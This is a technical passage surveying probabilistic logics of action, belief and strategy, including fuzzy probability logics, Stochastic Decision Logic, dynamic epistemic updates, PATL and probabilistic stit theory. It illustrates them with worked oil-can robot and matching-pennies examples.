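△⟨tune⟩Pr(*success*) → ⟨tune⟩△Pr(*success*).

The supremum of the probabilities is 1, so the left side has degree 1. But no setting reaches 1, so △Pr(*success*) has degree 0 after every outcome and the right side has degree 0. The whole formula then has degree 0. This cannot happen in a finite frame, because the highest of finitely many values is always the value at some outcome. The formula's negation can therefore be true, but only in an infinite model, so the logic lacks the finite model property.

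Removing • and →Π restores the property, and the PSPACE result then holds over all frames. This also removes △, which is defined using →Π. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár know of no result on whether the problem is decidable for the full language over all frames.

They also found two fragments in which an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a set of formulas can all have degree 1. Both consist of rules of the form φ1 ⊙ … ⊙ φn → χ, where φ ⊙ ψ is a form of "and" with degree v(φ) + v(ψ) − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Each part of a rule is Pr(λ) or its negation, possibly with modalities in front, which are boxes in *universal* rules and diamonds in *existential* rules. Inside Pr, both fragments allow a single proposition with either boxes or diamonds in front, but not a joint event such as p ∧ q.

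These limits are severe. Neither fragment has △ or a constant such as 0.7, so the bound "at least 0.7" is out of reach. (Universal rules can express a threshold of ½, by adding a spare proposition q and requiring Pr(q) and ¬Pr(q) to be equal.) The fragments also differ in what they can express about the warehouse:

- The claim that flipping the switch cannot *raise* the chance of success much is the existential rule ⟨flip⟩Pr(*right*) ⊙ ¬Pr(*right*) → 0.
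- The claim that it cannot *lower* the chance much, Pr(*right*) → [flip]Pr(*right*), belongs to neither fragment. Universal rules require a box on the left if there is one on the right, and existential rules cannot have a negated Pr behind a diamond.
- A universal rule can express the weaker claim that *some* outcome of the flip leaves the chance nearly as high. This is equivalent to the previous claim only if the flip has exactly one outcome.

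For an engineer who wants to show that an action does no harm, the missing claim is probably the most useful of the three.

### Can a truth degree be a probability?

A long-standing objection is that truth degrees and probabilities follow different rules. In a fuzzy logic, the degrees of two formulas determine the degree of their conjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* points out that probabilities don't work this way. For one toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5. "Heads and heads" also has probability 0.5, but "heads and tails" has probability 0, so no rule can compute the probability of a conjunction from the two numbers alone. *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) cites Dubois and Prade's related complaint that researchers often confuse the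 degree of belief in a hypothesis with the truth value of a proposition.

The two-layer syntax answers the first objection. The statements inside Pr are true or false at each state, and the measure alone determines the probability of p ∧ q. Fuzzy rules combine only the formulas outside Pr. After a grab from the floor, Pr(*full*) ⊙ Pr(*holding*) has degree 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, while Pr(*full* ∧ *holding*) has degree 0.7. The logic does not require these degrees to be equal. The implication from the first formula to the second holds everywhere, and it expresses the conjunction law for lower bounds in a single formula.

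It is less obvious that "α is probable" should be true to exactly the degree that α is probable. If α has probability 0.3, many people would call the statement false, not 30% true. But the logic does not depend on this reading of Pr. *Classical and Fuzzy Two-Layered Modal Logics for Uncertainty* (Baldi, Cintula and Noguera, 2020) shows this by translating between fuzzy formulas and the linear inequalities of Fagin and colleagues. A translated formula has degree 1 in exactly the models where the original inequality is true, and the translations preserve entailment in both directions. For polynomial inequalities, the paper uses a fuzzy logic with products. One can therefore treat truth degrees as a notation for arithmetic.

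The two-armed robot illustrates the difference between the notations. Let L and R be the formulas ⟨left⟩Pr(*holding*) and ⟨right⟩Pr(*holding*). The left arm is at least twice as likely to succeed as the right exactly when

R → ¬(L → R)

has degree 1, because ¬(L → R) has the value of L − R, or 0 if that is negative. With chances of 0.72 and 0.36 the degree is 1. If the left arm's chance drops to 0.71, the inequality L − 2R ≥ 0 becomes false, while the fuzzy formula still has degree 0.99. The translations put △ in front of the formula to remove this tolerance, so that negation and implication behave as they do in ordinary logic.

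The inequality is easier to read. The fuzzy approach is simpler in other ways, since it needs only the one operator Pr, where the other language has a separate operator for each possible inequality. Baldi and colleagues also compare the axioms. On top of the axioms for the two underlying logics, the fuzzy version needs only three axioms about probability and one rule. One axiom, for instance, gives the probability of a disjunction:

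Pr(α ∨ β) ↔ ((Pr(α) → Pr(α ∧ β)) → Pr(β)).

The right side equals Pr(α) + Pr(β) − Pr(α ∧ β). The version with inequalities needs a similar set of probability axioms, plus seven more for manipulating inequalities. The fuzzy version uses Łukasiewicz logic in place of those seven.

The translations cover logics with a single probability measure and no actions or knowledge. The correspondence is no longer exact once actions or knowledge are added. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár compare their 2026 logic with a modal one by Fagin and Halpern, and find that each can express things the other cannot. Their logic can state that two agents consider α equally likely without giving a number. Fagin and Halpern's cannot, because each of its inequalities concerns only one agent, but it can nest probability statements, as in "B thinks it at most 50% likely that A knows that A's own probability for p is at least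 2/3". The two-layer syntax doesn't allow Pr inside Pr, so it rules out such statements, as well as a direct counterpart of the nested bound ⟨a⟩≥q ⟨b⟩≥r φ, in which the second bound is part of the event whose probability is bounded by the first. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) accepts a similar loss of expressive power on the grounds that many applications don't need that power.

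## The chance of an outcome and the agent's belief about it

Before the oil-can robot tries to grab the can, the chance that it will end up holding it is 0.7. After the attempt, the chance that it is holding the can is 1 if the grab worked and 0 if it failed. A robot that can't see or feel its gripper doesn't know which, so it should still give *holding* a probability of 0.7. This probability comes from the robot's belief state, which is its probability distribution over the states it might be in.

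The same distinction applies to a fair coin. Before the toss, heads has a chance of 0.5, and inspecting the coin would not give a better number. If someone has already tossed the coin and covered it with a hand, it has landed heads or tails, and 0.5 is only the degree of belief in heads of an agent who hasn't seen it. Lifting the hand would change that belief to 0 or 1. An agent that stored only 0.5 could not work out whether it was worth paying to look.

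An agent can also be unsure what an action does. Suppose a robot's gripper is equally likely to be a new one, which succeeds 99 times in 100, or a worn one, which succeeds once in 100, and that all misses are harmless. The next grab works with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, the same as for a gripper that is known to work half the time. After one visible miss, the gripper known to work half the time still has a 0.5 chance of success. But the robot that was unsure about its gripper should now be 99% sure that it is worn, and its next grab works with probability 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02.

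A modeller can represent this doubt as doubt about the state, as with the dry or greasy floor. The agent then needs probabilities for the different conditions of the gripper, but it may have no basis for assigning them.

### Which probability to bet on

Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, asked which probability an agent should use for something like the covered coin. Their answer depends on what the agent's opponent in a bet knows. If the opponent hasn't seen the coin either, an even bet on heads is fair, and the agent should use 1/2. An opponent who has seen the coin can choose to offer the bet only when it shows tails, so an agent that accepts will always lose. Against this opponent, the agent can say only that heads has probability 0 or 1, without knowing which.

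In this framework, one definition gives both the chance of an outcome and the agent's belief about it, depending on what an opponent knows. The agent calculates the probability of the outcome using only the situations that it considers possible and that fit the opponent's knowledge. If the opponent knows exactly what the agent knows, these are all the situations the agent considers possible, and the result is the agent's belief. If the opponent knows the entire past, only the possible futures of the actual situation remain, and the result is the chance.

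*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) points out a cost of Halpern and Tuttle's refusal to put probabilities on nondeterministic choices. Alice picks either a fair coin or a double-headed one and tosses it repeatedly, and Bob doesn't know which coin she picked. The framework gives Bob one probability of heads for each coin, 1/2 and 1. Suppose he then learns that the first 100 tosses all landed heads. For toss 101 the framework still gives 1/2 or 1, although a fair coin would produce such a run only once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. If Bob had a prior probability p that Alice picked the double-headed coin, Bayes's rule would raise it to

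p / (p + (1 − p)/2¹⁰⁰),

which is very close to 1 unless p is astronomically small. Without p there is no such number.

*Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* gives a similar example, a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. After 66 heads in 99 tosses, updating each of the two distributions separately still leaves the probability of heads on the next toss at "1/3 or 2/3", even though that record is 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) times as likely if the probability is 2/3 as if it is 1/3. An agent that has to learn what its actions do therefore needs either prior probabilities or a separate measure of evidence.

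### Stochastic Decision Logic

Stochastic Decision Logic (SDL), which Rens and colleagues published in 2015, has separate operators for chance and belief. Its models are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are MDPs whose state the agent must infer from noisy observations. An SDL model has transition probabilities T(w, α, w′), which sum to 1 or 0 as before, and a probability O(ς | α, w′) of observing ς when action α has led to state w′. It also has a reward for each state and a cost for each action in each state.

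The main formulas are as follows, and each "≥" can also be <, ≤, = or >:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ ⇒ [α]ψ ≥ q | In every state where φ is true, α leads to ψ with chance at least q |
| Bφ ≥ q | The agent's belief state gives φ probability at least q |
| UΛ ≥ r | The sequence of actions Λ has expected utility at least r |
| ⟦α+ς⟧Θ | Θ is true of the agent's belief state after it does α and then observes ς |

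Chances appear only in general laws like the one in the first row, and B applies only to propositional formulas. SDL can therefore express how strongly the robot believes that the can is full, but not how strongly it believes that a grab has at least a 0.7 chance of working.

If b is the old belief state, doing α and then observing ς gives the new one, b′, by Bayes's rule:

b′(w′) = O(ς | α, w′) × (the sum over all w of T(w, α, w′) × b(w)) / N.

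The sum is the probability that α leads to w′, averaged over the states the agent might have started from. Multiplying by O(ς | α, w′) gives more weight to states where the observation was likely. N is the total of these products over all w′, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If N is 0, the update is impossible, and ⟦α+ς⟧Θ is false for every Θ.

### Grabbing and weighing

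The oil-can model in the 2015 paper has two propositions, *full* and *holding*, and its own probabilities. The robot can grab the can only when it isn't already holding it. Grabbing leads to a full can in the gripper with probability 0.8, an empty can in the gripper with probability 0.1, and an empty can outside the gripper with probability 0.1. These probabilities apply even if the can was empty beforehand, which is a fault in the specification. Grabbing produces the uninformative observation "nil". The robot can then weigh the can and get a reading of light, medium or heavy.

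One of the published queries is whether the robot's belief in *holding* is above 0.85 after it grabs, weighs and reads "medium":

⟦grab+nil⟧⟦weigh+medium⟧ B *holding* > 0.85.

| | Full, held | Full, not held | Empty, held | Empty, not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Belief after the grab | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of reading "medium" | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
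| Product of the last two rows | 0.16 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.0333 |
| Belief after the reading | 0.716 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.149 |

The grab can happen only in the two "not held" states, so N is 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45 for the first update. Both states lead to the same distribution, which becomes the new belief state. For the second update, N is the sum of the products, 0.2233. The belief in *holding* is then (0.16 + 0.03)/0.2233, or about 0.851, just enough for the query to be true.

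The "medium" reading lowered the robot's belief that it is holding the can, which was 0.9 before weighing. The scale gives a random reading when the gripper is empty, so "medium" is more likely then than when the robot holds a can. "Light" would have lowered the belief to 0.796, and "heavy" would have raised it to 0.946. The average of the three possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each reading is, is 0.9. A robot therefore can't expect a measurement to raise or lower its belief on average. Haddawy's averaging rule is the counterpart for chance.

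Rens and colleagues point out that the conclusion still follows from less information. A designer may specify only that the can is full with probability 0.7, without saying how likely the robot is to be holding it in that case. This doesn't matter because, as the table shows, any division of the 0.7 gives the same beliefs after the grab. In another variant, the designer specifies that a full can in the gripper gives the reading "heavy" with probability 0.7 and "medium" with probability *at least* 0.2. The probability of "medium" could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3, and the final belief anywhere from 0.851 to 0.890. SDL has a procedure for deciding whether a conclusion follows from such partial information.

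### Adding up utilities

The utility of a single action is the expected reward of the present state minus the expected cost of the action. For a longer sequence, one adds the utility of the remaining actions after each possible observation, multiplied by that observation's N. Rens and colleagues show that drinking twice after the grab has utility at most 7, and the exact value is 6.925. An empty can in the gripper has reward 10, an empty can outside it −5 and a full can 0, and each drink costs 1. The first drink therefore contributes

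0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5.

Drink is executable with probability 0.9. It always empties the can, and leaves it in the gripper with probability 0.95. So the second drink contributes

0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 − 1) = 7.425.

The plan includes a second drink from the empty can because SDL counts the reward of the state in which an action starts, not the state it leads to. Without the second drink, the plan's utility would be only −0.5. Anyone who writes a query with U has to add a further action so that the reward of the final state is counted.

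The factor 0.9 also shows that U and B treat dead ends differently. If the robot can't drink, U counts the rest of the plan as zero. An update divides by N, which removes the dead ends from the robot's beliefs.

### A trap in the second grab

Rens and colleagues introduce SDL with another question, whether after grabbing twice in a row the robot believes to degree at least 0.9 that it has the can. In their model it does, but its degree of belief is exactly 0.9, the same as after one grab. A robot that starts without the can has a 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 chance of getting it within two tries, so the second grab should have raised the belief.

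Updating on a second grab doesn't help, because grab is impossible while the robot is holding the can, so the update discards every state in which the first grab worked. Only the state in which the first grab failed remains, and from there the second succeeds with probability 0.9. In the usual oil-can frame, too, the update gives a belief of 0.7 after two grabs, while the chance of getting hold of the can within two tries is 0.84.

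The right number depends on what the robot notices. Suppose the arm can't grab when the gripper is full, and the robot can tell whether the arm carried out a grab. Then if the arm carries out the second grab, the first one must have failed, and 0.9 is correct. If the robot sent the command twice and noticed nothing, it should be 99% sure that it has the can. A designer can get this answer from SDL by adding a law that a grab changes nothing when the robot is already holding the can. With the initial beliefs in the table, which allow that the robot was holding the can from the start, the result is 0.9955. SDL then no longer treats a grab as impossible when the robot is holding the can, but this robot couldn't have detected that impossibility anyway.

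### What the agent intended and what happened

Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, who treat noise as nature's choice among exact actions, give a weight to every situation the agent considers possible. The degree of belief in φ is the weight of the situations where φ is true divided by the total weight. Belle (2023), in *Actions, Continuous Distributions and Meta-Beliefs*, praises this theory for letting a designer specify initial beliefs only as precisely as the available information allows. But a single axiom determines the weights from whether each action was possible, how likely it was and what the agent couldn't observe. Belle finds that this makes it hard to see how beliefs change, and offers a modal logic that separates these factors.

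In Belle's logic, a noisy action such as move(x, y) has two arguments. The robot intends to move x units towards a wall but actually moves y units, and it knows x but not y. A sensor action such as sonar(z) has only the reading z, which the robot knows. To find the robot's belief after some actions, one sums over every value that each unknown y might have had, weighting each value by its likelihood, or integrates if the quantities are continuous.

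Suppose a robot is 11 units from the wall but knows only that the distance h is between 10 and 12, with every value equally likely. It tries to back away by 2 units and actually moves 2.32, so h becomes 13.32. If its movement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, its belief that h is at least 11 rises from 0.5 to about 0.96. With exact movements it would have risen to 1. Belle's logic can describe both the robot's real position and its belief in one formula:

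[move(−2, −2.32)](h = 13.32 ∧ B(h ≥ 11) ≤ 0.97).

SDL has no such formulas, because the truth of an SDL sentence depends on the model's laws and the belief state, not on which state is actual. So it cannot express that the robot is wrong about something.

If the robot then tries to move back 2 units, its belief that h is at least 10 is only about 0.74, although it was certain of this at the start. The two moves cancel out on average, but their errors accumulate, so the robot needs its sensors to reduce the uncertainty.

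Belle's definition of belief multiplies the weights by the likelihood of each sensor reading but never divides by the total of the resulting weights, which Belle assumes is always 1. In the published example, the robot backs away and then gets sonar readings of 11.5 and 12.6, after which its belief that h is at least 11 is supposed to be 0.98 or more. But the weights then add up to about 0.002, so no statement could have a degree of belief above that. Dividing by the total, as Bacchus and colleagues do and as SDL does with N, makes the example work.

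Belle's language also allows beliefs about beliefs. An agent that believes α to degree r is certain that it does. The agent's epistemic state can be a set of distributions, in which case Bα = r is true only if all of them give α probability r. A further operator means "this is all the agent believes", and it can be used to derive what the agent doesn't know. For example, if all a robot is certain of is that the can is full, it follows that the robot doesn't know the floor is dry. This wouldn't follow just from the robot being certain that the can is full, because it could also be certain that the floor is dry.

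### Updating on events

Probabilistic dynamic epistemic logic describes each action by a separate model of the events that might take place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* presents a version by van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi with three kinds of probability:

- prior probabilities, the agent's beliefs before the event;
- occurrence probabilities, which give how often each event happens in a given kind of state;
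- observation probabilities, which give how likely each event seems to the agent from its own perception of what happened.

The new probability of a state together with an event is proportional to the product of all three. In this version, events convey information but leave the facts unchanged. *Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras* (Conradie, Frittella and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which an event can also change which propositions are true, as a physical action does.

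Suppose the oil-can robot knows that it is in the floor state. It grabs and hears a noise that sounds like a can falling over. The prior probability of the floor state is 1, so only the other two kinds matter:

| Event | Occurrence | Observation | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| catch | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| miss | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| knock | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

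The robot should be only 47% sure that it knocked the can over, because knocks are rare, although the noise alone would make it 80% sure.

A robot that hears nothing has equal observation probabilities for the three events, and its new beliefs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Writing μ(φ) for the robot's probability of φ, the formula

[knock](¬*holding* ∧ μ(*holding*) = 0.7)

is then true in the floor state. It means that after a knock, the robot isn't holding the can but still thinks it 70% likely that it is. The language has no operator for chance as such. One can add an observer that knows the starting state but sees nothing of the event, and this observer's beliefs will equal the chances. In effect, Halpern and Tuttle's definition of chance becomes a character in the model.

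The logic can rewrite any question about beliefs after an event as a question about beliefs before it. For the robot that heard the noise, μ(*holding*) is at least r after the event exactly when

0.07 × μ([catch]*holding*) + 0.02 × μ([miss]*holding*) + 0.08 × μ([knock]*holding*) ≥ 0.17 × r

before it. The robot is certain that a catch would put the can in its gripper and that the other events would not. The condition is therefore 0.07 ≥ 0.17 × r, and r can be up to 0.41, as in the table. The general axiom, as Conradie and colleagues print it, leaves out the observation probabilities. It would give 0.7 here, so it is correct only when these probabilities are equal.

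All the updates so far fail when the agent observes something it had given probability 0. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, whose logic the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, avoid this by taking conditional probability as basic. For any two states, their models give the probability of each, given that one of them is the actual state. For example, a robot may be certain that it caught the can, but also believe that if it didn't, a miss is twice as likely as a knock. If it then finds its gripper empty, it gives a miss probability 2/3. In SDL, N would be 0 and the corresponding update would have no result.

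### Doubt about what a program does

In all these examples the agent knows how likely each outcome of its action is. In *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (PEDAL), Logan (2026) considers an agent who lacks this knowledge. The agent, Anne, has a program that behaves in a definite way, but she has only tested it or read part of it, so she isn't sure what it does. A PEDAL model has a fixed set of states and a probability distribution over ways of drawing the programs' arrows between them. For a formula γ of ordinary dynamic logic, Pr(γ) is the total probability of the ways that make γ true.

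Suppose Anne is 60% sure that whenever A is true, a successful run of program p makes B true, and 60% sure that whenever C is true, a successful run of program q makes D true. A third program can run p if A is true and q if C is true. It always ends with B or D true if p and q are both correct. By the conjunction law for lower bounds, the probability that both are correct is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so Anne should be at least 20% sure of that outcome. Logan shows that no higher bound follows. For example, both programs might be correct with probability 0.2, only p with probability 0.4, and only q with probability 0.4. If A and C can be true together, the third program may then run whichever part is faulty.

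Logan concludes that without further information Anne ought not to be more than 20% sure. This goes further than the proof, which shows only that 0.2 is the highest probability her two beliefs guarantee, and those beliefs are also consistent with much higher confidence. If she thinks the two programs' faults are independent, the probability that both programs are correct is 0.36. She could even be certain of the combined program, since p might fail to make B true and always make D true instead. At the end of the paper, Logan makes the more defensible claim that Anne must justify any confidence above 0.2.

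PEDAL has a complete set of axioms and rules, but one rule needs infinitely many premises. It lets one conclude that Pr(γ) ≥ r after proving that Pr(γ) ≥ r − 1/k for every sufficiently large whole number k. Logan suspects that restricting probabilities to a finite set of values would make this rule unnecessary.

The arrows in a PEDAL model have no probabilities of their own, so the language can express that Anne is 60% sure a grab *never* fails, but not that she is 60% sure it works at least 7 times in 10. She also has no doubts about the current state, because any formula that doesn't mention programs must have probability 0 or 1. The language has no operator for learning from a run, so a failed test cannot lower her confidence. SDL suits the robot whose gripper may be worn better, if the designer makes *worn* a proposition and writes separate laws for a gripper that is worn and one that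 isn't. If the robot can see whether a grab has worked, one miss raises its belief in *worn* from 0.5 to 0.99.

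## Choosing actions: policies, strategies and other agents

The oil-can frame doesn't determine the probability that the robot ever drinks the oil, because it leaves open which actions the robot takes. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far. Together, the frame and a policy determine the probability of every outcome.

### Policies and runs

From here on, the robot can also wait in any state, which leaves the state unchanged, so there is always a next state. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and a history is a finite beginning of a run. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategy in general as a function that gives each history a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent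 policy may also use earlier ones. A deterministic policy always gives one action probability 1, while a randomised policy may divide the probability among several actions.

| Policy | Type | Holding the can after one step | Ever drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab on the floor, drink when held | memoryless, deterministic | 0.7 | 0.74375 |
| The same, but give up after two grabs | history-dependent, deterministic | 0.7 | 0.714 |
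| On the floor, grab with probability 0.6, otherwise wait; drink when held | memoryless, randomised | 0.42 | 0.74375 |
| Always wait | memoryless, deterministic | 0 | 0 |

Giving up after two grabs takes memory, because the robot is in the same floor state after the second miss as after the first.

To find the probability of a run's beginning, one multiplies step by step. If the history h ends in state s, and the policy σ gives action a the probability σ(h)(a), then the probability of h followed by t is

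P(h) × (the sum over all actions a of σ(h)(a) × T(s, a, t)).

Under the randomised policy, the robot is still on the floor after one step with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and it moves from the floor to the held state with probability 0.42. A run therefore begins "floor, floor, held" with probability 0.52 × 0.42 = 0.2184. The probabilities of all such finite beginnings also determine the probabilities of properties of whole runs, such as "the robot drinks at some point".

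### Every policy, some policy, a known policy

The claim that a robot "can get the oil with probability at least q" is stronger or weaker depending on which policies it covers:

- every policy achieves the outcome with probability at least q;
- some policy does;
- the agent knows a policy that does.

The claim about every policy fails for drinking the oil at any q above 0, because the robot might always wait. The claim about some policy is true for q up to 0.74375. Claims about every policy are more useful for safety. For example, every policy avoids wasting the oil with probability at least 0.74375, because even the most wasteful one knocks the can over with probability 0.125 and spills the oil while drinking with probability 0.13125.

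An agent can know that some policy achieves a given probability of success without knowing which policy does. Suppose there are two closed cans on the floor, one full of oil and one empty, and the robot can't tell them apart. It has time for one grab, which gets hold of the chosen can with probability 0.7. If the full can is on the left, "grab the left can" gets the oil with probability 0.7, and if it is on the right, "grab the right can" does. The robot can therefore know that some policy achieves 0.7, but it doesn't know which one, because it can't rule out either position and each policy gives probability 0 if the full can is on the other side. Tossing a fair coin to choose a can gives 0.35 in either case, which is the highest probability the robot can guarantee.

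Kurpiewski and colleagues define both kinds of ability. *Objective* ability requires a strategy that works from the actual state, while *subjective* ability requires a single strategy that works from every state the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. Neither definition uses the agent's belief state. If the robot were 90% sure that the full can was on the left, grabbing that can would, by its own estimate, succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, yet its subjective ability would still be only 0.35.

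### What a coalition can ensure

Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL) extends these claims to several agents. Taolue Chen and Jian Lu published it in 2007, building on the non-probabilistic logic ATL by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman. Its models are stochastic games, in which all the agents choose actions at the same time and the state and the combination of actions determine a distribution over next states. Zhang and Pang (2010), in *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations*, give this grammar, apart from small changes of notation:

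- φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥q ψ
- ψ ::= Xφ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ

A φ-formula is true or false at a state, and a ψ-formula is true or false of a run. Xφ means that φ is true in the next state. φ₁ U φ₂ means that φ₂ is true at some point and φ₁ is true until then. U≤k also requires φ₂ to become true within k steps. Fφ, read "eventually φ", is short for ⊤ U φ. C is a coalition (any set of agents), and "≥" can also be >, ≤ or <.

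The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥q ψ is true at a state if the members of C have strategies that make a run from that state satisfy ψ with probability at least q, whatever strategies the other agents use. According to *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2024), the original PATL also allowed the condition "exactly q". Later versions dropped it, partly because its meaning was problematic and it was hard to check.

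Suppose the oil-can robot shares the room with a cleaner, who decides at the moment of the grab whether to keep the floor dry or wet it. A grab succeeds with probability 0.7 on a dry floor and 0.4 on a wet one. In the floor state:

- ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩≥0.4 X *holding* is true, because the robot can grab and the cleaner can do no worse than wet the floor.
- ⟨⟨robot, cleaner⟩⟩≥0.7 X *holding* is true, because together they can choose a grab and a dry floor.
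- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩≥0.1 X *holding* is false. With an empty coalition, the outcome must have the required probability under every choice of strategies, and the robot might wait.

In PATL with a single agent, the empty coalition expresses "every policy" and the coalition containing the agent expresses "some policy". PATL formulas don't name actions, whereas ⟨grab⟩≥0.7 *holding* names the action grab.

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤1/4 X *selected* means that the group C has a strategy that keeps the probability of *selected* at or below 1/4 in the next step. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) instead reads it as a limit on C's power to get the current candidate selected. In the paper's example, a hiring committee interviews candidates one at a time. If the voters agree, their decision is certain to take effect, and if they disagree, chance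 decides. When C contains all the voters, the formula is true because they can all vote no, but they could also make selection certain by all voting yes. The formula for limited power is ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩>1/4 X *selected*, which means that C has no strategy that guarantees a probability above 1/4.

The kind of strategy allowed affects both what agents can achieve and how hard it is to check. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a PATL formula is true in a given game if agents see only part of the state and can remember everything they have seen. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes decidable, and no harder than without probabilities, if the coalition uses only memoryless deterministic strategies. But this restriction excludes choosing actions at random, which can be a coalition's best option.

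### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Ada and an opponent, the Devil, each say "heads" or "tails" at the same time. Ada wins if they say the same thing. If she uses a deterministic strategy, the Devil has a strategy of always saying the opposite, so she can't guarantee a probability of winning above 0.

Suppose Ada says "heads" with probability p. She wins with probability p if the Devil says "heads", and 1 − p if he says "tails". She can guarantee only the smaller of the two, which is largest at p = 1/2. So with randomised strategies, ⟨⟨Ada⟩⟩≥1/2 X *match* is true, but the formula is false for any bound above 1/2. The order of the quantifiers in PATL lets the Devil's strategy depend on Ada's, but not on which word she happens to say.

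The difference is even larger if they play until there is a match. *With a little help from your friends* (2023) describes a penny-matching game that a player wins with probability 1 by flipping a fair coin each round, because an endless run of mismatches has probability 0, as with the robot's misses. A player who chooses deterministically could lose every round.

A team's chances also depend on who can see which coin. In *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026), Bertrand and Claude join Ada's team, which wins only if everyone, including the Devil, says the same thing. Teammates may share "dice", random numbers between 0 and 1 that the Devil can't see.

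| Team | Sources of randomness | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Bertrand | separate | 1/4 |
| Ada and Bertrand | one shared die | 1/2 |
| All three | separate | 1/8 |
| All three | one die for each pair | about 0.278 |
| All three | one die for everyone | 1/2 |

In the case with one die for each pair, each player sees two of the three dice. Brice and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to say "heads" if both are at least some number α, and "tails" otherwise. All three say "heads" if every die is at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three say "tails" if at least two dice are below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. The Devil will choose the less likely of the two, so the team chooses α to make the two probabilities equal, which gives α ≈ 0.347 and a chance of about 0.278.

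Zhang and Pang's definition of PATL multiplies the agents' individual probabilities, so the agents randomize independently. Ada and Bertrand can therefore ensure a match with probability only 1/4. The paper also states that the best probability a coalition can guarantee for ψ and the best the other agents can guarantee for ¬ψ always add up to 1. That conflicts with the definition, because here they add up to 3/4. The Devil can guarantee a mismatch with probability only 1/2, since Ada and Bertrand could both say whatever he is more likely to say. The statement is correct if the coalition acts as a single player, which requires shared randomness.

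In some games, a player can guarantee success with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1. In Zhang and Pang's example, a player hides or runs in each round, while an opponent with a single snowball throws it or keeps it. The player is safe if they run when the opponent keeps the snowball, or hide when the opponent throws it. The player loses if they run when the opponent throws it. If the player hides and the opponent keeps the snowball, they play another round.

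If the player hides with probability 0.99 in each round, a throw hits with probability 0.01. If the opponent never throws, the player eventually runs and is safe. The player is therefore eventually safe with probability at least 0.99, and hiding with a higher probability brings this guarantee closer to 1. But a player who always hides may never get away, since the opponent can keep the snowball forever. ⟨⟨player⟩⟩≥q F *safe* is therefore true for every q below 1 and false for q = 1. Zhang and Pang show that a best strategy always exists when the number of rounds is limited.

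### Seeing to it that, with a chance of success

While PATL describes what agents *could* ensure, stit theory (short for "seeing to it that"), a philosophical theory of agency, describes what an agent's present choice does ensure. In its usual form, an agent sees to it that φ only if its choice guarantees φ whatever the other agents do at the same time. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, objects that this doesn't allow for actions that fail. For example, someone may choose to open a door, believing that nobody is on the other side, when another person is holding it shut.

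Broersen's formula [ag xstit≥c]φ means that the agent ag makes a choice that it believes has a chance of at least c of bringing about φ in the next state. The agent knows its own choice and assigns a probability to each choice the other agents might be making. Its believed chance of success is the total probability of the combinations of others' choices that would lead to φ, where the probability of a combination is the product of the agent's probabilities for the choices in it. For example, if an agent trying to open a door believes that two other people might be holding it shut, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1, and either could keep it shut alone, its believed chance of opening the door is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

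A formula is true or false at a state paired with a history. A history here is a complete course of events, including what every agent actually chooses. So [ag xstit≥0.855] *open* can be true even though the door stays shut. Chance events can be included by treating "nature" as one of the agents. In that case, a robot that has the worn gripper but thinks it has the new one sees to it, with a believed chance of 0.99, that it gets hold of the can, although its grabs work once in 100 tries.

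Broersen requires the agent to assign a probability above 0 to every choice the other agents really have. This makes [ag xstit≥1]φ equivalent to the ordinary stit formula, because if the agent believes the chance of φ is 1, no choice by the others could prevent φ. The logic therefore can't represent an agent who is wrongly certain of success. The paper also reverses the inequality in its rule that a lower bound implies any smaller one.

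Broersen then defines an agent as attempting φ if none of its other options has a higher believed chance of producing φ and at least one has a lower chance. Buying a lottery ticket can thus be an attempt to win the jackpot, even though winning is unlikely. No choice can be an attempt at both φ and ¬φ, because their chances add up to 1, so a choice that gives φ a higher chance than an alternative does must give ¬φ a lower one.

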